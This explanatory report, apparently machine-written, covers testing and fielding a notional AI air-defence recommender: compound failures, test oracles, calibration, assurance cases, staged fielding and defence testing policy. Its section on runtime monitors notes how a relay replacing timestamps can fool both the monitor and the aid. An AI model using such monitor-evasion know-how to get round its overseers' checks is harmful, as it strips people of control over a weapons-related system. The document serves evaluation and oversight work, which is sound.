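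Shah also divides responsibility between steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could appear. In the invented results, jamming adds 4 points if it comes first and 26 if decoys are already present, an average of 15. Decoys add 3 or 25, an average of 14. Together, these shares account for the full 29-point rise in the failure rate, from 2 to 31 per cent. Removing only the jamming would cut the failure rate by 26 points, not 15, so the shares do not measure the benefit of a repair. Shah checked the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

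Giving later stages the original data might help the chain recover from an early fault. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested this in a language-model pipeline by planting a wrong result in the first stage and then showing later stages the original problem. Recovery depended on whether those stages could work out the right result again. Sending the camera image to the aid's recommender might therefore let it correct a wrong label, but no later stage can reconstruct an IFF reply that never arrived.

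### Deciding what counts as right

All these failure rates depend on a test oracle, the rule or reference testers use to decide whether an output was right. In a simulation, testers know which aircraft are friendly, but that truth alone can be an unfair standard for a recommender working from corrupted inputs. Suppose the team gives an ideal fusion program the same inputs and the correct error rate of each source. If that program would also have favoured engagement in 10 of the 31 wrong runs, a better recommender could not have prevented those 10. They still count as failures of the whole aid, but the remedy has to be better inputs or a rule that delays the decision.

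Several actions are often acceptable in the same situation. If an unidentified aircraft is 100 seconds away, the aid could reasonably suggest another IFF query, a radio call or continued tracking. A test oracle that accepts only one of them would mark the other two as errors. It is better for experienced officers to list the acceptable and unacceptable actions for each situation before the runs begin, so that the aid's answers cannot influence them. If the officers disagree, the team can report the result under each officer's list.

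Testers can also write rules about the order of events, such as "the aid must not rank engagement first until the aircraft has had time to answer IFF". A program can check such a rule in every run, regardless of the advice's wording, but only if the recordings include the events in the rule.

*SETA* uses another kind of oracle, metamorphic relations, which state how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Testers can check these relations without knowing the ground truth. For example, rotating the whole map by 90 degrees should not change the aid's ranking, and adding a valid IFF reply should never make engagement rank higher. An aid that is consistently wrong would pass such checks, so they can supplement other oracles but not replace them.

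Using a language model as the judge is quick but risky. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that a model's verdicts change when testers reword the scoring rules without changing the meaning. They recommend using model judges to explore results and choose which runs to examine, but not for certification.

Mistakes by the oracle distort small failure rates most. If it misjudges 5 per cent of runs in every condition, the measured baseline rises from 2 to 6.8 per cent, while the measured excess falls only from 22 to 19.8 points. Mistakes are more dangerous when their rate differs between conditions. If the oracle misjudges 15 per cent of runs with both stresses and none elsewhere, the measured excess grows to almost 28 points, although the aid has not changed. This could easily happen, since runs with both stresses are the most confusing to judge. To check, two officers can separately judge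 a sample of runs without knowing which condition each run came from.

### Measuring how the aid degrades

Two aids with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One may report low confidence when it is wrong and recover within seconds, while the other keeps giving wrong answers with high confidence. The team therefore also needs measures such as confidence and recovery time, taken separately in each condition.

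Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. When the fusion engine gives a 90 per cent probability that a track is hostile, about 90 per cent of such tracks should be hostile. Suppose the team collects 900 of these tracks in ordinary conditions, of which 92 per cent are hostile, and 100 under combined stress, of which 60 per cent are. Across all 1,000 tracks, 88.8 per cent are hostile, so the engine looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident under stress.

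The mix of traffic also matters, as it did for Patriot. Evidence that makes an aircraft 90 per cent likely to be hostile when half of all aircraft are hostile makes it only 50 per cent likely when a tenth are. Testers should therefore check calibration with a realistic share of friendly aircraft, or correct for the difference.

The deferral rate is the share of runs in which the aid asks for more information instead of recommending an engagement or ruling one out. Some apparent improvements are due to a rise in this rate. Suppose an update cuts wrong recommendations under combined stress from 31 to 10 per cent of runs, but the aid now defers in 70 per cent. It makes a firm recommendation in only 30 runs out of 100, and a third of those are wrong. The aid defers more often, but its firm recommendations are no more accurate than before. The extra deferrals may still be worthwhile if the officer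 has time to investigate.

The team can compare results with no stresses, one and two to see how steeply performance falls. In the invented results, the aid is right in 98 per cent of runs with no stress, an average of 94.5 per cent with one and 69 per cent with both. The first stress lowers accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and adding the second lowers it by another 25.5. A rival aid that scored 95, 91 and 87 per cent would look worse in a demonstration with no stresses but be much safer under an attack that combined both.

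Recovery time should start when good data returns and end when the aid assigns the right identity and keeps it. If a jet regains its friendly label after 12 seconds, loses it at 20 and regains it for good at 95, the recovery took 95 seconds. As with officers' detection times, the team should report the share of runs that recover within a useful time, such as 60 seconds, instead of an average, because some runs will never recover.

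A single average can conceal the worst result completely. Suppose 90 per cent of real encounters involve neither jamming nor decoys, 5 per cent involve jamming alone, 4 per cent decoys alone and 1 per cent both:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Wrong, old version | Wrong, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Jamming | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Decoys | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 1% | 31% | 80% |
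| Weighted average | | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The new version has the better average, yet under combined attack it is wrong four times out of five.

Reporting only the worst combination of conditions would also mislead readers, because some combinations look bad by chance. Suppose the team tests 27 combinations ten times each, and the true failure rate is 5 per cent in all of them. There is still about a 27 per cent chance that at least one combination will fail three or more times. The team should publish the failure rate and number of runs for every combination, then test the worst ones again before asking the engineers to look for a cause.

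## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field the system

After testing, an authority outside the test team must decide whether units may rely on the notional air-defence aid. Official rules settle part of that question by specifying the required tests, but the main American rules on testing AI don't cover models that recommend whether to fire.

### American rules and their exclusions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main US policy on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and parts of it are well suited to testing for compound failures. Testers must consider each AI model and "the combined outcomes of such models". They must combine live equipment with simulations to safely study how the system performs in "degraded states". They must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and withhold a set of test data from the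 developers.

However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department plans to add both when test procedures mature. Testers would have to judge the combined outcomes of the aid's whole chain of models, but the manual does not cover the last one, the recommender, because it is a generative language model. The recommender still has to pass the Department's general software tests, but testers would have to devise much of the AI-specific testing themselves.

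The Department of Defense also publishes non-binding guidebooks on test methods. The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that take no physical action. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) fills part of this gap because it covers learned models such as the aid's vision model. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance, and warns that covering arrays and standard experimental designs may miss the worst cases. But it discusses generative AI only briefly and describes testing it as "still in its infancy".

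That guidebook also summarises the Chief Digital and AI Office's test frameworks, which cover the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operations. Compound failures can arise at every level except the first. The office's 2024 guidance, as Richard and colleagues cite it, also notes that a system can behave in ways that nobody can trace to one component. This advice is useful, but it does not replace a required procedure for testing a language model inside a chain.

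| Rule or guide | Status | Vision model | Language-model recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Required | Covered | Excluded |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Covered | Brief description only |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | Excluded with the rest of the aid | Excluded with the rest of the aid |
| Directive 3000.09 | Required | Only if the aid counts as part of a weapon system | Only if the aid counts as part of a weapon system |

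Little of this seems to have changed. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) announced a second edition of the AI guidebook that would add generative AI and reinforcement learning. A year later, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed only the first edition. But the log also omits the September 2025 guidebook, so the missing entry is weak evidence that the second edition hasn't been published. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, showed no change to Manual 5000.101 as of July 2026.

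The last row of the table concerns the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous weapons to be reviewed before development and again before fielding, and reviewers must check that the test plans include realistic conditions and possible enemy action. Analysts disagree about whether software like the aid should face similar reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

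President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering an updated directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. Those do not appear to be public either, but the memorandum allows for classified versions.

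### British and NATO rules

Britain makes more use of the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, teams must add AI-specific risks to the wider safety case, and suppliers must provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from. This approach could suit compound failures, since a safety case for the whole air-defence unit ought to explain what happens when the vision model and the data link fail together. But a team could list each AI risk separately without considering how they combine.

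The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, warns that a contested radio environment is hard to reproduce on British ranges, and that routine live tests of connected systems will become "prohibitively expensive". The ministry plans to combine simulation with range tests and to gather evidence throughout a system's life, including from exercises and operations. It also expects some software to need updates within hours or even minutes, and warns that constant development could exceed the country's capacity to test. The guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough to field a system.

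The trade body techUK has published an article arguing that Britain should fund AI assurance as critical national infrastructure, because the Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI initiatives under way. Some techUK members could profit from such funding, but it is fair to ask who will evaluate so many systems.

NATO's guidance is more general. Its principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and a 2024 revision of its AI strategy proposed a shared network for testing. Members still need their own detailed procedures, which leaves a gap if the neighbouring unit in the air-defence example belongs to an ally. Each country could test its own end of the data link without discovering that one side timestamps a track when it is measured and the other when it is transmitted.

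### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and they consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents.

For example, a team might claim that under jamming the aid rarely recommends firing on a friendly jet, and offer 300 successful runs as evidence. The claim and the results could both be accurate, but the runs would not support the claim if the simulated jammer blocked only the data link and a real one would also block IFF, and a reader who checked only the test results would not notice the difference.

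Richard and colleagues conclude that the available evidence cannot support broad claims about how a system of agents will behave. Narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. These could cover one role in stated conditions, or rules that ordinary software enforces before an action takes effect, such as the requirement for stale friendly tracks.

The idea of stated operating conditions comes partly from the self-driving industry, where engineers list the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive itself. Such lists are harder to write for war, because an enemy will look for conditions that are not on them. A system may also be unsafe in some of the listed conditions. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that learned models can behave unacceptably at scattered points throughout the tested range, as well as at its edges.

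Assurance cases need not slow fielding. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework for US defence AI, meant to help field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. A commander may find a short case with three well-supported claims more useful than a long report that leaves out what the tests established.

### A worked claim for the air-defence aid

One claim for the notional aid might look like this. The figures are invented.

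| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a friendly aircraft is more than 60 seconds' flight away, the aid ranks engagement first in fewer than 2 per cent of encounters |
| Conditions | One airfield; software version 3.1; one jammer; up to three decoys; up to 20 friendly aircraft; friendly tracks up to 90 seconds old |
| Evidence | One failure in 300 simulated encounters drawn at random from those conditions; no failures in 40 encounters on real equipment |
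| Argument | In a live jamming trial, the simulator correctly predicted how often IFF and the data link failed together |
| Remaining doubt | Two jammers; decoys the red team did not think of; errors that the simulator and the aid share |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if a model, a data format or the enemy's equipment changes |
| Owner | The air-defence commander, who can switch off the recommender |

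One failure in 300 runs gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1.6 per cent, which supports the claim, but the 40 runs on real equipment give a limit of 7.2 per cent. Supporting a limit of 2 per cent with real equipment alone would take 149 encounters without a failure. The claim therefore depends heavily on the simulator, and it would lose most of its support without the live jamming trial, even if every test result stayed the same.

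Enough evidence for the claim may still not be enough to field the aid. Suppose 50 friendly jets return in these conditions each month. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the aid would wrongly recommend firing on one of them. If the watch officer has no second source and catches only 20 per cent of wrong recommendations, as in the earlier example, the unit would fire on a friendly jet in most months:

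50 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.8

The true error rate may be much lower than 2 per cent, but the evidence does not establish that. To show that the unit would fire on fewer than one returning jet in 1,000, the team would need an upper limit of 0.125 per cent on the aid's own error rate, which takes about 2,400 runs without a failure. The commander might reasonably decide to hide the aid's recommendations whenever the officer has no second source.

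A full case would contain several claims, and their weaknesses can combine. If five claims each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. If all five rest on the same simulator, one undetected error in the simulator could make them all wrong. Reviewers should therefore check which pieces of evidence support more than one claim.

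People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. After a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed 14 people, an official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. One defence against this is to pay a separate team to look for conditions in which the case's claim is false.

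### Fielding in stages

Some evidence will come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision. For the air-defence aid, the commander could expand its use in four stages:

1. The aid runs alongside the crew, but nobody on watch sees its output. Testers later compare its identifications with the truth.
2. Officers see the fused tracks but no recommendations.
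3. Officers see recommendations when IFF and the data link are working.
4. Officers also see recommendations in the degraded conditions that the assurance case covers.

The first stage carries little risk, but it cannot show whether officers will rely on the aid too much. Each later stage needs its own check of how crews behave.

The commander should require a certain number of encounters under each relevant stress before moving to the next stage. A fixed number of months is not enough, because the dangerous combination may never occur in that time. Suppose it arises in 1 per cent of encounters and causes a wrong recommendation half the time. After 200 encounters, there is still a 37 per cent chance that nobody has seen a failure. At a quiet airfield with no jamming, the chance is close to 100 per cent. If the required encounters do not occur naturally, the commander should create them in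 exercises.

An urgent threat may justify skipping a stage. The commander should then record what evidence is missing and tell the crews, so that a temporary exception does not become routine.

### Monitoring and fallback modes

Under Manual 5000.101, testers must support monitoring after fielding, with measures such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Engineers can do this through runtime assurance, in which a simpler program watches the AI component and limits what it can do when conditions become unsafe.

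The aid's monitor would check whether current conditions still match the assurance case. It might measure the age of each friendly track, count the aircraft nearby and check the IFF set for signs of jamming. It should take these measurements as directly as possible. If the monitor reads the same timestamps as the fusion engine, a relay that replaces them will give both the wrong track ages.

Frequent false alarms would make the monitor useless. Suppose it checks the aid once a second and wrongly reports a problem in 0.1 per cent of checks. In an eight-hour watch it would make 28,800 checks and raise about 29 false alarms. Requiring three bad checks in a row would eliminate nearly all of these if they were independent, but it would delay real alarms by two seconds. If short bursts of interference cause the false alarms, several will often come in a row and the rule will help much less.

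The team also needs to decide what the aid does after a real alarm:

| Problem | Fallback | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| One source is stale | Mark the source and rank identification first | Whether the officer notices the warning |
| IFF and the data link are both down | Show tracks but hide recommendations | Whether the crew still performs as well as an unaided one |
| Clocks disagree | Show radar and camera data separately | Whether the officer can handle the extra work |
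| A software update performs badly | Return to the previous version | Whether that version can read current messages and rules |

Testers should test each fallback as part of the system, including the switch to it. A recommendation made just before the data link failed might remain on the screen, and an officer could act on it after the decision aid had withdrawn it. An unstable link might also switch the recommendations on and off every few seconds. The red team should also try to trigger the fallback by jamming the link just before an attack.

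### Retesting after updates

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for retesting a fielded system. According to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the department's operational test office (DOT&E) keeps programmes under oversight if they plan substantial updates or if the threat changes. The office may keep AI-enabled programmes under oversight until their process for testing updates is proven.

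NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If this works as intended, a supplier could not secretly replace the aid's language model. But the evidence can also go out of date without any change to the aid, for example if the neighbouring unit updates its software or the enemy buys a better jammer. The six-month limit in the assurance case is a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

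The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

- **New rules for opening fire:** rerun the recommender's tests and a sample of whole-chain runs.
- **A retrained vision model:** check its confidence scores first, because the designers tuned the fusion engine to the old model, then rerun the chain.
- **A new language model:** repeat the recommender tests, the 300 random runs and the crew test. A more persuasive explanation could change how officers behave even if the rankings stay the same.
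- **A new partner on the data link:** repeat the tests for late, duplicated and wrongly timed messages.

Testers can save time by replaying stored runs through the old and new versions of the system and examining the cases where the results differ. They should also add new runs, since engineers may have tuned the update to the stored ones.

The crew test described earlier is likely to be the slowest part. It has 24 crews working four watches each, or 96 watches. One simulator running two eight-hour watches a day would need 48 days, and four simulators would need 12. If the supplier releases a new model every month, a team with one simulator will fall further behind with each release.

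### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's policy is to move much faster than that. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that set up seven priority projects to "accelerate war-winning efforts". According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy required the Department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by law.

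NSPM-11 reinforced this policy in June. Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept fielding their own. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

There is a serious case for fielding systems quickly, because troops also die while they wait for better equipment. An airfield under drone attack, for example, cannot wait years for a perfect aid. In October 2026, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo also aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth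 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The earlier crew figures suggest how many errors might result from delaying the aid. With links down in a tenth of encounters, unaided crews misidentified 33 aircraft per 1,000 encounters, while crews with the aid accepted about 10 wrong recommendations. Leaving aside correct recommendations that officers overrule, crews without the aid would make about 23 more errors per 1,000 encounters. But the aid did worse than unaided crews during outages, so its advantage would disappear if links were down in more than about 58 per cent of encounters.

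The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity for independent review. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth said the office had duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Two months earlier, CNAS, the think tank that published *Safe and Effective* (2025), had said that establishing rigorous methods for checking military AI was "more critical than ever".

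The armed services' own agencies still carry out operational tests despite the cuts. But DOT&E reviews test plans for the most important programmes and is independent of the services that want to field the systems. A smaller office has less time to notice that a plan tests jamming and decoys separately but never together.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they argue that the Department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026 it raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. They also argue that rushed testing could defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a system if nobody has worked out how it fails.

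They also cite weaker evidence, an April 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Several generations of models have come out since, and the benchmark tested what models remembered, whereas the aid's recommender reads its facts from a track list. Tests of the recommender itself would be much better evidence.

Supporters of the policy can reply that NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars. It requires testing and calls for a test range for national security AI. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. They are mostly right. The memorandum gives several officials specific tasks, such as writing test methods, but puts nobody in charge of assurance as a whole, and the test range depends on Congress funding it. They are less accurate in saying that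 the memorandum sets a one-month deployment deadline. It calls for rapid adoption but does not set that deadline.

Better testing could also save time, because finding a bad timestamp is quicker during design than in a finished system. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended involving testers earlier in weapon programmes and testing in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

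A 30-day target seems workable for a model that summarises documents for staff who can check the originals. For the air-defence recommender, it would be reasonable only if the unit had enough simulators and crews to repeat the tests in that time. Otherwise, it is better to field the parts that the evidence supports and keep the old language model until the new one has passed. If the waiver board removes a test, the assurance case should list the missing evidence under remaining doubt, so that the commander knows what was left untested to save time.

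### A checklist for judging a test report

One bad answer to the questions below can outweigh many good ones. For example, if the team tested the wrong version of the software, its other results may not apply.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which versions did the team test? | An earlier language model, or one with different settings |
| Did it run the whole chain? | It tested each component and assumed the parts would work together |
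| Which stresses occurred at the same time? | Jamming, decoys and stale data appear only in separate tests |
| Did the tests vary timing and continue after links returned? | Every outage started at the same point and the run ended when it did |
| How did the team choose its runs? | It calculated a failure rate from runs chosen to find failures |
| How many runs and failures did each combination have? | The report gives one average for all conditions |
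| Who decided which outputs were right? | The developers decided after seeing the results |
| What supports the simulator? | Live trials with clear links only |
| Could the red team adapt? | It repeated a fixed list of known attacks |
| Did trained crews face planted faults? | Crews knew when the faults would occur, or always had a second source |
| How did unaided crews perform? | Nobody measured them |
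| Which tests did officials waive or leave out? | The report does not list them |
| What happens outside the tested conditions? | The officer is expected to notice |
| When does the evidence expire, and who can switch the system off? | There is no date and no named person |
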